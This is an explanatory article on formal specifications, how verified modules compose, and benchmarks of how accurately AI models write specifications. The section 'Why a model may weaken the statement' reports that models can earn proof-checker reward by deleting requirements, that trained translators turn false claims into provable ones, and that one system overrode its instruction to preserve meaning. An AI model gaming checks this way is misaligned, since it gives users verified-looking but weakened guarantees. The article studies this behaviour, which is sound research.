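But a missing score doesn't prove that a specification is weak. Dafny may have failed to find the proof, or the check may be too demanding. One of the supposedly faulty specifications describes swapping the first and last items of an array. Zeng and colleagues criticize it for not requiring the array's length to stay the same, but an array's length can't change in Dafny.

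The test also rejects specifications that leave choices open on purpose, such as one that lets letters with the same date appear in either order. Requiring equivalence would force such a specification to include a decision that users don't care about.

At the other extreme, a specification that copies the code easily gets the score, even if the code is wrong. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) warns that a model that sees a faulty program while writing the specification may encode the fault as a requirement. Models can also misread or simplify the task. GPT-5 had the highest rate of equivalent pairs on the new problems in VeriEquivBench, at 2.65%, but Zeng and colleagues found that many of these pairs solved a simpler problem than the one the user had posed.

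### Small proofs that use the specification

The short test proofs for the AutoCLRS textbook project avoid some of these difficulties, because a specification can leave choices open as long as it is strong enough to prove each test's expected result.

Microsoft Research had AI agents write such tests for all the algorithms in AutoCLRS. They found gaps in the specifications of eight algorithms and judged the other 44 precise enough.

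One gap was in the specification of a hash table, which stores items in a fixed number of slots. The function that inserts an item returns "true" if it succeeds and "false" if the table is full. Its specification described what happens in each case but not when each case occurs, so a function that always returned "false" and stored nothing would have met it. The test created an empty table with three slots, inserted an item and looked it up. The agent couldn't prove that the insertion succeeds, which revealed the missing requirement.

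A more serious gap affected Prim's algorithm, which finds the links with the lowest total weight that connect every point in a network. The test used three points, with links of weight 1, 2 and 3, so the right answer is the links of weight 1 and 2. The specification constrained the chosen links too loosely for the agent to prove this, and it allowed wrong answers even though the algorithm had a valid proof. Agents needed several rounds to strengthen the specification and complete the new proof.

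A test proof can also fail because the expected result is wrong, but people can usually check that result by hand because the examples are small. It's much easier to see that the cheapest links cost 1 and 2 than to judge a general definition of a cheapest network.

A small test can also miss a gap. For example, inserting an item into an empty table doesn't test what happens when two items map to the same slot. An agent that writes both the specification and the test can also make the same mistake in both, or fit the specification to the test, for instance by specifying a sorting function only for lists of three items. Microsoft Research hasn't seen such fitting in practice, but suggests having a separate agent write the tests and hiding them from the agent that writes the specification.

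## Why correct modules can still fail when combined

Most programs consist of many functions or modules, each with its own specification. This keeps proofs manageable, because a proof about one module can use other modules' specifications and ignore their code. But the specifications have to be compatible, and together they have to ensure that the whole program does what people want.

### What a function leaves unchanged

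Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VERDICT*, give the example of a C function that reverses an array by swapping pairs of items, working inwards from both ends. It calls a function `swap`, which has this specification:

    swap(a, i, j)
      requires   positions i and j exist in the array a
      ensures    a[i] and a[j] have exchanged their values
      changes    only a[i] and a[j]

The last line is a frame condition. It lists everything the function may change, so anything not on the list stays as it was.

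For the array 1, 2, 3, 4, the first swap gives 4, 2, 3, 1 and the second gives 4, 3, 2, 1. Without the frame condition, the specification would allow the second swap to overwrite the 4 at the front. The code of `swap` doesn't do this, but the verifier uses only the specification, so it couldn't prove that `reverse` works.

Lin and colleagues describe three ways in which the specifications of a function and its caller can conflict:

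- The function promises too little. If `reverse` has no useful postcondition, a program that calls it on 1, 2, 3 can't show that the result is 3, 2, 1.
- The function demands too much. If `swap` required i to be at least as large as j, `reverse` would break this rule on its first call.
- The caller demands too little from its own callers. If `reverse` doesn't require the array to be as long as the caller claims, it can't show that the positions it passes to `swap` exist.

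All three make a proof fail, so someone finds out.

### Promises that depend on each other

A function runs when another function calls it, but a web server and a database run side by side, and each can disturb the other at any time. Their specifications therefore often take an assume-guarantee form, in which a component guarantees something as long as its surroundings meet an assumption. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) writes this as ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩, which means that any system that contains the component M and satisfies A also satisfies P. The simplest rule for two components is:

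    if     ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩              M₁ guarantees P as long as A holds
    and    ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩           M₂ guarantees A in any surroundings
    then   ⟨true⟩ M₁ with M₂ ⟨P⟩   together they guarantee P

For example, a database might guarantee that it never sells a seat twice, as long as the web server never sends the same order twice. If the web server meets that condition regardless of what the database does, no seat is sold twice.

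Two components often depend on each other's promises. *A Logical View of Composition* points out that showing each promise holds whenever the other does is not enough, in general, to conclude that both hold, because that reasoning is circular.

Suppose two programs share the variables a and b, which both start at 0. The first program repeatedly copies b into a, and the second repeatedly copies a into b.

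| First program's promise | Second program's promise | Does each keep its promise if the other does? | Do both keep their promises? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a is always 0 | b is always 0 | yes | yes |
| a eventually becomes 1 and stays 1 | b eventually becomes 1 and stays 1 | yes | no |

In the first row, neither variable can be the first to change from 0, because each program only copies the other variable, which is still 0. In the second row, each program waits for the other to produce a 1, so both variables stay at 0 forever.

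The first row contains safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. If a program breaks one, it does so at a definite step. The second row contains liveness properties, which require that something eventually happens, and there is no definite step at which a program breaks them. Circular reasoning works for safety properties under some further conditions.

One such condition is that a component's guarantee must hold for at least one step longer than its assumption about its surroundings. Abadi and Lamport's *Conjoining Specifications* adds this requirement because "if the assumption holds, so does the guarantee" is too weak on its own. It permits a run in which the component breaks its guarantee first and its surroundings break the assumption later, since the component satisfies the specification whenever the assumption turns out to be false.

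### Two blinking lights

It is hard to build a large specification from small ones the way programmers build programs from modules, though beginners often expect to. In *Why Specifications Don't Compose*, Hillel Wayne explains why, using two lights, x and y, each specified to switch between on and off at every step. He tries to combine the two specifications so that everything true of each light alone stays true.

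| Attempt | Problem |
|---|---|
| Both specifications hold at every step | The lights always blink at the same moment, so neither can be faster |
| At least one light blinks correctly at each step | While y blinks, x can take any value, even "paprika" |
| One light blinks and the other stays unchanged | y can blink forever while x never does |
| The same, but each light must blink infinitely often | x may stay on for two steps in a row, which its own specification ruled out |

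The second attempt shows a difference between specifications and programs. A line of a program that doesn't mention x normally leaves x unchanged, but a logical formula that doesn't mention x allows it to take any value. The third attempt fixes this by adding a frame condition for each light.

Wayne eventually solves this by changing the original specifications so that each light may also do nothing at any step. Both specifications can then hold at once, because the slower light does nothing at more of the steps. But neither specification can then require something to happen at the very next step, such as a light that is on turning off.

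Even this works only if the lights share no variables. Wayne next adds a flag z to both specifications. z must be on after x blinks and off after y blinks. A light that doesn't blink must leave z unchanged.

Suppose z is initially off. For x to blink, z has to turn on, but the specification of y requires z to end up off if y blinks and stay unchanged if it doesn't. So x can never blink. If z is initially on, y can never blink. Each specification makes sense alone, but together they prevent one of the lights from ever blinking. If both also require their light to keep blinking, no system can satisfy them.

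The fix is to write a new rule by hand, in which either x blinks by its own rule and y stays unchanged, or the reverse. Writing this rule requires looking inside both specifications, which composition was supposed to avoid. Wayne reports that people in the field tend to write one large specification of the whole system instead. Leslie Lamport, who created TLA+, titled one of his papers "Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder".

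### A blocked call that gets through

The blinking lights get in each other's way, which someone would notice when trying to prove that both keep blinking. Two modules can also work together smoothly and still do something nobody wants. Zave (1999), in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, describes many such cases, most of them involving telephone features. In one of them, Bob forwards all calls to Carol, and Carol blocks all calls from Alice:

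    Call Forwarding:  send Bob's calls to Carol, with Bob's number as the caller
    Call Blocking:    don't ring Carol's phone if the caller's number is Alice's

Suppose Carol has blocked Alice's number, and Alice calls Bob, whose calls are forwarded to Carol. Call Forwarding replaces Alice's number with Bob's because Bob is considered responsible for the forwarded part of the call. Call Blocking checks Bob's number, which isn't on Carol's list, and lets the call through. Both features meet their specifications, but Carol still gets a call from Alice.

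In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, notes that testing two components separately doesn't show whether they work together. But when each component has a proof against a "shared specification", he writes, "the composition is guaranteed correct by construction". A commenter in a Lobsters thread about the essay called this a mistake and cited Zave's cases. The commenter said that one of the most common ways verified code fails in production is that correct components together break a global requirement, but gave no figures. Another commenter wondered whether de Moura meant one global specification that every component refers to.

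On that reading, the claim is right. The shared specification has to include the requirement on the whole system, and someone has to prove that the components' specifications imply it:

    Call Forwarding and Call Blocking  ⇒  no call that Alice starts rings Carol's phone

This proof fails for the forwarded call, so the designers learn about the problem before Carol does. They could then make forwarded calls carry both numbers and have Call Blocking check both. The xv6 kernel proof is also consistent with this reading. Kaashoek and Zeldovich needed good specifications of the parts so that the proofs would combine, but their final theorem is about the whole system.

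If "shared specification" means only the interface between two components, the claim is much weaker, because proofs against an interface can't rule out violations of a requirement nobody wrote down. Such proofs do rule out conflicts like those between `swap` and `reverse`, and de Moura is probably right that many integration bugs are of this kind.

Writing down the global requirement can be the hardest part. Zave reports that well-established principles for the whole telephone system are "few and far between". Suppose Alice forwards calls to Bob, and Bob forwards calls to Carol. Whether a call for Alice should reach Carol depends on why they forwarded their calls, even though the phone settings are the same. If Alice is on holiday and Bob is her secretary, temporarily using Carol's phone, the call should go through to Carol's phone so that Bob can answer it. If Bob is on holiday and has forwarded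 his calls to Carol, his secretary, while Alice borrows his office, the call should ring in Bob's office, where Alice is working.

Designers also can't forbid features from affecting each other, because some useful behavior requires features to work together. In one of Zave's examples, a doctor phones a patient from home, and one feature shows the patient the doctor's professional number. If the patient calls back later, another feature uses that number to find the doctor.

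### Proving that the parts add up to the whole

The most direct remedy is to state the global requirement first and divide it among the modules. *Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2018) does this for VRASED, a system for checking over a network whether a small device contains malware. The checker sends the device a challenge. The device uses a secret key to compute a code from the challenge and the contents of its memory, and the checker tests whether the code is the one that clean memory would produce. Malware that obtained the key could forge the right code.

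The team split the guarantee into smaller properties, including these:

- Only the attestation code, which computes the reply, can read the key.
- The attestation code leaves no trace of the key in unprotected memory or registers when it finishes.
- Ordinary software can't read any leftover data after a reset.
- Nothing can interrupt the attestation code while it runs.

None of these properties is enough alone. Even if only the attestation code can read the key, an interrupt could give malware control while the key is still in a register. The team checked each hardware module against its own property with a model checker, a tool that explores every state a design can reach. The software that computes the code has a separate proof. The team then used a theorem prover to show that all the properties together imply secure attestation.

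The work also exposed a flaw in SMART, an earlier design. SMART's designers had assumed that a command to disable interrupts takes effect at once, but there is a short delay, during which an attacker could get the key. VRASED's own proof depends on seven assumptions, including that the compiler preserves the meaning of the verified software.

Dividing up a requirement works when one team controls all the modules. A module that strangers will use needs a specification that holds whatever the other code does. Suppose a safe has a function `take`, which hands over the contents to anyone who supplies the right password. Its postcondition specifies that the right password is sufficient to empty the safe. If a programmer later adds a function that lets anyone change the password, both functions meet their specifications, but a thief can now set a new password and use it to call `take`.

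Chainmail, a specification language that Sophia Drossopoulou and colleagues presented in 2020, lets programmers specify the conditions necessary for an effect. For the safe, the specification would require that the contents can disappear later only if someone outside the module has the password now. The new function breaks this rule because a thief without the password could still empty the safe. The specification covers every function in the module and every order in which outsiders might call them, so it also applies to functions that programmers add later.

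Meng and Jackson (2025), in *What You See Is What It Does*, reduce the number of places where modules can affect each other. They build an application from "concepts", such as passwords, posts and comments, which never call each other or read each other's data. Separate rules called synchronizations connect them. In simplified form, one might look like this:

    when    user u asks to delete comment c
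    where   u wrote c
    then    delete c

Any history of the whole application is an interleaving of the histories of its concepts, so the application can't make a concept do something that the concept's specification rules out. If the password concept never accepts a wrong password, it won't accept one in any application that uses it. Concepts avoid the problem with Wayne's flag because they don't share variables.

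But a requirement that involves several concepts depends on the synchronizations. Without the second line of the rule above, anyone could delete anyone's comments, even though every concept would still work as specified. When Meng and Jackson had an AI model generate a blogging application, the model left out this check that the person deleting a comment is its author. The benchmark's standard tests didn't cover this, and the researchers found it only by running their own tests. Their design makes such rules easy to find and read, but because the specifications are mostly informal, it doesn't prove that none are missing.

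Developers can also prove properties of a module before they know what code it will run with. *End-to-end Compositional Verification of Program Safety through Verified and Verifying Compilation* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines "open safety" for modules that call outside code. An open-safe module never crashes or has undefined behavior, as long as the outside code meets the conditions at the boundary between them.

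One example is a hash table with ten slots, each holding a list. A module in C manages the slots, and a module in Owlang, a small language modelled on Rust, manages the lists. The Owlang module also computes which slot an item belongs in, by dividing a number by the number of slots and taking the remainder. The first boundary condition is that the C module never passes zero as the number of slots, which prevents a division by zero in Owlang. The second is that the Owlang module always returns a number smaller than the number of slots, which prevents the C module from reading past its last slot.

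Each module calls the other, so each proof assumes that the other module is safe. This circular reasoning is valid because a crash happens at a definite step. Wu and colleagues verified each module separately, used verified compilers to extend the results to assembly code, and proved that the combined program is safe. The proof doesn't show that the table returns the right items.

### AI models and programs with several functions

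In *Local Success Does Not Compose*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models can write specifications that fit together. They built 400 Dafny programs with two to five functions each, removed the functions' specifications, and asked models to write new ones that would let Dafny verify the whole program. In 300 of the programs, each function's output is the next function's input. The best model succeeded on only 2% of these within eight attempts. On earlier benchmarks with single functions, models had succeeded more than 58% of the time.

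In one common failure, a function's postcondition was slightly too weak to establish the next function's precondition, which broke the proofs further along the chain. But combining functions may not explain the whole drop. According to the first version of their paper (2025), Xu, Li and colleagues deliberately chose complicated functions, and their programs needed about 3.5 times as many annotations as those in a standard single-function benchmark. The models in that version, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are also old now.

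AI models do much better when people have already written specifications that fit. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 94% of the proof tasks in *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), which come from verified Rust systems.

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gives agents specifications for a whole project and 90 minutes to write both the code and the proofs in Lean. The strongest agent, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, proved 87.3% of the specifications but finished only 27 of 43 projects. The unproved specifications in a project typically depended on the same few invariants, which the agent never found. Across all the agents tested, specifications about global properties, such as that an output accounts for every relevant input, were the hardest, with a failure rate of 47%. Specifications that merely referred to another module were hardly more difficult than others.

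Vero also accounts for errors in the specifications. An agent can submit a proof that no program satisfies all the specifications in a set, even though each can be satisfied on its own, as with the two lights that share a flag. Agents and researchers used this and similar checks to find several errors that human reviewers had missed.

The VERDICT system can repair specifications that don't fit together. Lin and colleagues give each function its own agent, which starts by guessing the specifications of the functions it calls. If an agent needs a stronger promise from one of those functions, it sends a request to that function's agent. If it has to add a precondition to its own function, the callers' agents check whether the callers can meet it. Changes pass between callers and the functions they call until the specifications agree or the agents use up their budget.

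The largest test was a 20,423-line C program that reads X.509 certificates, which websites use to prove their identity. With Claude Opus 4.5, VERDICT got practically all the checks for crashes and similar errors through the verifier in under six hours. An earlier tool, which wrote specifications for the innermost functions first and couldn't revise those specifications to suit the functions that called them, took about 70 hours and got 58% through. These checks don't test whether the program accepts only valid certificates.

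About 9% of the other conditions, most of which the agents had written themselves, remained unproved. Lin and colleagues' guarantee applies only to parts of the program in which every condition is proved. It also assumes that the preconditions of the outermost functions hold, which only the software that calls the certificate reader can ensure.

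## How accurately AI models write specifications

VERDICT and similar systems adjust specifications until a verifier accepts them, but the verifier doesn't check whether they match what people asked for. Several research groups measured how accurately models write specifications in 2026. On programming puzzles, the best general-purpose models wrote a correct specification on the first attempt for 58% to 78% of problems, depending on the benchmark. When models wrote specifications for existing systems, the specifications usually compiled but often didn't match the code.

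### Four kinds of error

| Error | Request | Specification | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak postcondition | Find the first position of a number in a sorted list | Accepts any position that holds the number | A wrong program can have a valid proof |
| Missing input assumption | Find the first position of a number in a sorted list | Doesn't assume that the list is sorted | A correct program may have no proof |
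| Impossible hypothesis | Translate the claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 | Makes x a natural number | A false claim has a valid proof |
| Changed reading | Give the area of a triangle from a side and its height | Applies only if neither length is negative | The proof may not cover every input the user had in mind |

The first two examples come from *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026). In the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, the first 20 is at position 1, counting from zero, but the weak postcondition would also accept position 3. The missing assumption causes the opposite problem, because fast search methods rely on the list being sorted and nobody can prove them correct for unsorted lists. A precondition can also assume too much. If it requires each number to be larger than the one before, the proof no longer covers lists with repeated numbers.

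A weak statement can look almost identical to the right one. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a theorem that certain functions reach a maximum, meaning that some point is at least as high as every other point. Swapping the order of "some" and "every" gives the statement that for every point, some point is at least as high, which is trivially true because each point is as high as itself.

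The impossible hypothesis comes from *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026), which changed correct steps in mathematical arguments into wrong ones and had AI models translate them into Lean. This step assumes 3ˣ = 5, so the correct value of 3ˣ⁺² is 45, nine times 3ˣ. When Kimina, a model trained for such translations, translated the altered step, it made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so anything follows from the hypothesis, including the false claim. When the step contained the correct 45, Kimina made x a real number.

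Ordinary tests can miss a precondition that no input can satisfy. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) deliberately wrote a bad specification for the request to return any integer larger than x. Its postcondition accepted all six correct results they tried and rejected all six wrong ones. But its precondition was "false", so it accepted none of the three inputs it should have covered, and any program would satisfy the specification. Nair and colleagues didn't measure how often models write such preconditions.

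OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the triangle specification in one of Nair and colleagues' tests. It is a sensible answer to a one-sentence request that doesn't mention negative numbers. Another author might reasonably apply the formula to all numbers, and the two specifications would disagree.

### Programming puzzles

Agarwal and colleagues tested six models on 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest website. Each model worked as an agent that could read documentation, run the Verus verifier and try its draft specification on three sample tests, with a budget of $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem. The researchers then turned each finished specification into a runnable program and ran it on about 230 tests per problem, nearly all of which the model hadn't seen.

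Many of the tests came from Codeforces "hacks", in which contestants look for an input that breaks another contestant's program after it has passed the official tests. These attempts supply realistic wrong results and invalid inputs, which a good specification has to reject.

| Model | Accepted everything it should | Also rejected everything it should |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 78% |
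| GPT-5.3 Codex | 77% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59% | 51% |

Three open models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6) got between 22% and 26% of the specifications right. Many of their specifications didn't compile.

Misunderstanding the problem doesn't explain most of the errors. When Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3 Codex to write ordinary Python programs for 187 problems it had specified incorrectly, it solved 153. The model was also unreliable at reviewing its own specifications, approving 49 of 191 that had failed a test.

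*AuxSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 300 problems from the practice website LeetCode. Models had to write each specification in Lean in two forms, one suited to proofs and one that Lean can run on test cases. A specification counted as correct if it compiled, passed the tests and satisfied several AI judges. Wang and colleagues also trained a fairly small open model, with 27 billion parameters, for this task. The table's last two columns show results on Verina, an older set of 189 Lean tasks with its own tests.

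| Model | LeetCode, first attempt | LeetCode, best of four | Verina, first attempt | Verina, with test cases in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 58% | 81% | 78% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30% | 60% | 42% | 85% |
| Kimi K3 | 44% | 84% | 69% | 78% |
| Specially trained 27B model | 66% | 84% | 85% | 92% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's score on Verina doubled when it was given the test cases, perhaps because they showed which reading of the request the author intended. Feedback also helped Claude Opus 5, which repaired 83% of rejected LeetCode specifications on the first try when given the error messages and failed tests.

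These scores are probably a little too high. Two of the researchers reviewed 100 specifications that their trained models had written and the automatic checks had accepted. They found ten errors, all in the definition of valid inputs. If that rate applies to the 27B model, its true score on LeetCode is closer to 60% than 66%.

### When the answer key is wrong

CLEVER, a collection of 161 Lean tasks, has a stricter test. A model's specification counts only if the model can prove it equivalent to a reference specification written by people. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested three agents on every task, running on Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The Claude agent did best but passed only 67 tasks, even after three rounds with different instructions.

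The agents often reported that the reference was wrong. Sosso and colleagues checked Claude's arguments and sent their findings to CLEVER's authors, who agreed that 80 of the 161 references were faulty. Of these, 15 had "and" where they needed "if … then", and 12 grouped their conditions wrongly. Nair and colleagues describe an error of the second kind in CLEVER's reference for the area of a triangle with side a and height h:

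    written:   a = 0  ⇒  (area = 0  and  (a ≠ 0  ⇒  2 × area / a = h))
    intended:  (a = 0  ⇒  area = 0)  and  (a ≠ 0  ⇒  2 × area / a = h)

The written version requires nothing unless the side is 0, so it would accept an area of 999 for a triangle with side 2 and height 3.

Another 13 references were sound, but the requests could reasonably be read in other ways, and none of Claude's specifications matched the references. Sosso and colleagues therefore also counted specifications that were a valid reading of the request. By this measure, Claude succeeded on 159 tasks (99%), compared with 42% under CLEVER's own rule. The higher figure depends on the agent's own judgement, though the researchers inspected its work.

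Asking Claude to list every valid reading of a task hardly helped it match the reference specifications. It wrote 290 specifications for 105 tasks and matched the reference on only 11 of the tasks.

CLEVER's rule could also accept worthless answers, because it counts two specifications as equivalent if no program can meet either of them. Claude passed two tasks this way. Proving programs correct didn't reliably expose the faulty references either, since Claude wrote programs that provably met 34 of them.

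Wang and colleagues found a smaller problem in their own answer key: 22 of the 300 LeetCode references needed correction. In nine cases, both forms of the specification contained the same misunderstanding, so proving that the two forms agreed couldn't reveal it.

The testing software can fail even with good references. Nair and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol in four set-ups on all 350 tasks from Verina and CLEVER, but had usable behavioural tests only for Verina. Of the 756 attempts on Verina, 185 passed, 469 failed and 102 produced no result. At least 357 of the 469 failures involved errors in the testing software, so we can't tell from this experiment how often the model was right.

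### Proofs of incomplete specifications

In *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 400 tasks in C, Java, Rust and Python. For each task, the model read a request, wrote a specification, and then wrote code and tried to prove that the code met its own specification. The researchers had listed what each specification should require, and an automatic solver checked whether the model's version implied every item. For preconditions, the solver checked that the model hadn't excluded any valid inputs.

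Without repairs, the models produced verified code for 71% of the tasks, but both verified code and a complete specification for only about 44%. Nearly two in five verified programs therefore had a specification that failed the completeness check. Some of those specifications may have been complete, since anything the solver couldn't interpret received no credit.

Claude Sonnet 5 was the best of the four, at about 60%. Its results varied greatly by language, with 100 tasks in each:

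| Language | Verified code | Verified code and a complete specification |
|---|---|---|
| C | 73 | 30 |
| Java | 90 | 65 |
| Rust | 96 | 68 |
| Python | 79 | 76 |

C programs manage memory directly, so their specifications must also state which memory the program may use and change. The first column alone makes Claude look nearly as good at C as at Python.

Qian and colleagues tried to improve the specifications by having models first list the requirements in the request, then translate the list into a specification and check for omissions. The specifications became more complete but harder to meet. In Rust, Kimi K2.7 Code produced verified code for 60 tasks, down from 91. Combining this method with repeated repairs to the code raised Claude Sonnet 5's overall score to 65.5%.

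Repairing only the code helps much less when the specification is incomplete. For DeepSeek V3.2 in C, repairs raised the number of verified programs from 34 to 60, but the number that also had a complete specification rose only from 8 to 11.

### Why a model may weaken the statement

Qian and colleagues didn't let models change a specification while repairing the code. Without this rule, changing the specification can be the easiest repair. Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list, but the code returns the first one. The specification requires the result to be in the list and to be at least as large as every item, so the proof fails. The model can fix the code or delete the second requirement, and the proof checker will accept the result either way.

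If training rewards a model whenever the checker accepts a proof, the model earns the same reward for proving the full statement as for deleting a line and proving the weaker one, which is often less work. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward, so the model may learn to weaken statements without anyone intending it. Tolmach and Klaus make this argument about agents rewarded for finishing proofs.

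Cornish and colleagues' results fit this explanation, though they concern mathematics rather than programs. They compared four models trained specifically to translate mathematics into Lean with four general-purpose models (Qwen Plus, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7). All the specialized models often turned false claims into provable ones, and the one that translated correct claims best generally did this most often. Cornish and colleagues think this is probably a side effect of training models to produce statements that Lean can prove. The general-purpose models did it less, but they are also much larger, so training may not be the only reason for the difference.

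A model can satisfy a tool by correcting a statement as well as by weakening it. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean and revises each translation until it compiles. Experts judged that it misrepresented 2% of the students' correct steps and 18% of their incorrect ones. In 12 cases, the student had made a small error, such as multiplying matrices whose sizes don't match. The statement wouldn't compile with the error in it, so the system corrected the error, even though it had been instructed to preserve the student's meaning.

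Wang and colleagues designed their training to prevent some of these shortcuts. They gave their models no reward for hard-coding the answers to test cases, and little for tests that any specification would pass. When generating training examples, they froze each part once it passed its checks, so that later repairs couldn't weaken it.

### Describing systems that already exist

Some specifications describe how an existing system works so that tools can search the description for design flaws. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI models can write these specifications in TLA+. Its eleven systems have between 175 and 5,360 lines of code and range from simple locks, which keep two threads from using the same data at once, to databases spread over many computers.

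SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+* (2026) reports a rerun with eleven newer models. Nearly all their specifications had correct syntax. To measure whether the specifications matched the code, the team recorded real runs of each system and split them into steps, each consisting of the state before an action, the action and the state afterwards. A tool then checked whether the specification allowed each step. The leading models averaged about 46% on this measure and about 41% on a separate check of whether their specifications satisfied the invariants that each system should maintain.

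The team asked Claude to specify etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several computers and uses a published method called Raft to keep them consistent. Claude's specification had valid syntax and ran, but its substance was essentially that of the specification in the Raft paper's appendix, with very little about etcd. Checking it could reveal flaws in Raft, but not mistakes that etcd's programmers made when implementing Raft.

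Claude Sonnet's description of ZooKeeper, which coordinates groups of servers, had similar problems. When ZooKeeper's servers elect a leader, each server keeps only the latest vote from every other server. The description kept the old votes as well, a pattern common in textbooks, so votes could pile up in a way that never happens in ZooKeeper. It also ignored messages from a later round. A real server moves to the later round and then processes the message, which happens in every election.

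The benchmark can't check parts of the code that didn't run during the recording. A blog post also titled *SysMoBench* (2026) criticizes the benchmark's lack of variety, since five of the seven distributed systems solve closely related problems of getting computers to agree.

Agents may already have overcome much of the difficulty. Specula, an agent the SysMoBench team built for this kind of work, gets full marks for matching the code and for the invariants. But a specification that matches the code reproduces the code's mistakes, as the line-by-line copy of CPython did.

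### Properties that can't fail

SysMoBench gives models templates for the invariants, so it doesn't test whether they can decide which properties are worth checking. Hillel Wayne looked at this in March 2026, in *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*. About 4% of the TLA+ specifications on the code-sharing site GitHub now mention Claude, and Wayne examined a project whose author seemed to be a beginner. In simplified form, one part of its TLA+ specification looks like this:

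    step:      detected becomes true, and decision becomes "block"
    property:  if detected is true, then decision is "block"

The property only repeats what the step does, so checking it could catch a typing mistake in the step but can't show whether the design is safe. Another file, written in the specification language Alloy, had the same weakness and didn't compile, so the author can't have run it.

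Wayne sees models write "obvious" properties in almost every AI-written specification. These properties fail only if someone forgot a condition or didn't update a variable. Formal methods are most valuable for "subtle" properties, which fail because of unlucky timing or a combination of events several steps apart. Wayne and a client tried to get Claude to write a good liveness property, but it couldn't, even with explicit instructions.

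Experts seem to get better results. Wayne quotes an AI-assisted specification by Cheng Huang, which requires that a read never returns a version of the data older than one the system has already saved. This property could fail in ways that are hard to foresee. But Huang's system already had a complete specification in another language, so the model may have had less to work out. Wayne also warned that his whole article might be obsolete by June.

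### Newer models and larger programs

The strongest general-purpose models in these tests were Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Since then, Anthropic has released Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI has released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google has released Gemini 4. These newer models will probably do better. In CLEVER's original evaluation, the best systems completed only one of the 161 tasks, writing both a specification equivalent to the reference and a program that provably met the reference. Claude Opus 4.6 later completed 59, though it had better tools and more time.

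Most of the benchmark tasks involve a single function, and small error rates add up in larger programs. If a model got each specification right 78% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get ten in a row right only about 8% of the time. At 99%, it would get all ten right about 90% of the time. This calculation is pessimistic for a large system, because many of its functions are easier than contest problems, and proofs that join the parts can expose some of the errors. Those proofs can't expose an error in the requirement for the whole system, and none of these benchmarks tested whether a model could write that requirement from a request.

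Contest problems are also unusually clear, because they state the allowed inputs and the required output and include worked examples. Requests for ordinary software often leave these details out. Most of these scores measure how well models translate a clear request, which is only part of writing a specification for real software.

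## How well people can judge a specification

A person is supposed to notice when a model gets a specification wrong. In experiments, people misread formulas of only a few words and tended to approve wrong specifications, which gives little support to the idea that anyone can check a specification if it is short enough.

Most of these experiments use temporal logic, which describes how a system behaves over time. The standard version, linear temporal logic (LTL), adds operators such as `always`, `eventually` and `until` to ordinary logic. Engineers use it to verify systems and to plan what robots do.

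### No cookie until the homework is done

Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), in *Eventually, Understanding*, a presentation on misconceptions about LTL, use an example like this one:

    (no cookie) until (homework done)

In linear temporal logic (LTL), "no cookie until the homework is done" means that the homework eventually gets done and that the child has no cookie before then. Some readers think it allows the homework never to get done, as long as the child never has a cookie, which is what most parents would mean. Others think it requires the child to have a cookie as soon as the homework is done.

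| What happens | LTL | Reading 1: homework is optional | Reading 2: cookie is compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homework done, cookie at that moment | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Homework done, never a cookie | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
| Homework never done, never a cookie | forbidden | allowed | forbidden |

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied how people misread LTL. Two of them had attended a talk where a roboticist made a mistake while introducing the logic, and the audience, some of whom knew LTL, didn't spot it. The team first had 90 students on a logic course write questions and answer each other's. It then gave the most revealing questions to three more groups:

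| Group | Errors translating LTL into English | Errors translating English into LTL |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

The students had all had lessons on LTL, and most of the researchers worked in formal methods. Even so, about half of the 2021 students, nine of the 11 later students and two researchers thought that the second part of an `until` formula might never happen.

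If AI models write the formulas and people only read them, the lower error rates in the middle column matter more. But those rates are for single formulas about coloured lights or a toy locomotive, and researchers still got about one in seven wrong. Participants also had no tools to show them which sequences of events a formula allows, and such tools might have prevented some errors.

Some mistakes about LTL are more dangerous than others. Suppose a specification requires a door to stay locked `until` someone enters the code. Taken literally, it requires someone to enter the code eventually, which no lock can ensure. The proof will fail, and someone will look into it. A formula that allows too much gives no such warning. When Greenman and colleagues asked for a formula meaning that a red light is on in exactly one state, two formal methods researchers and 15 students made the mistake in this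 one:

    eventually (red, and from the next state on, always not red)

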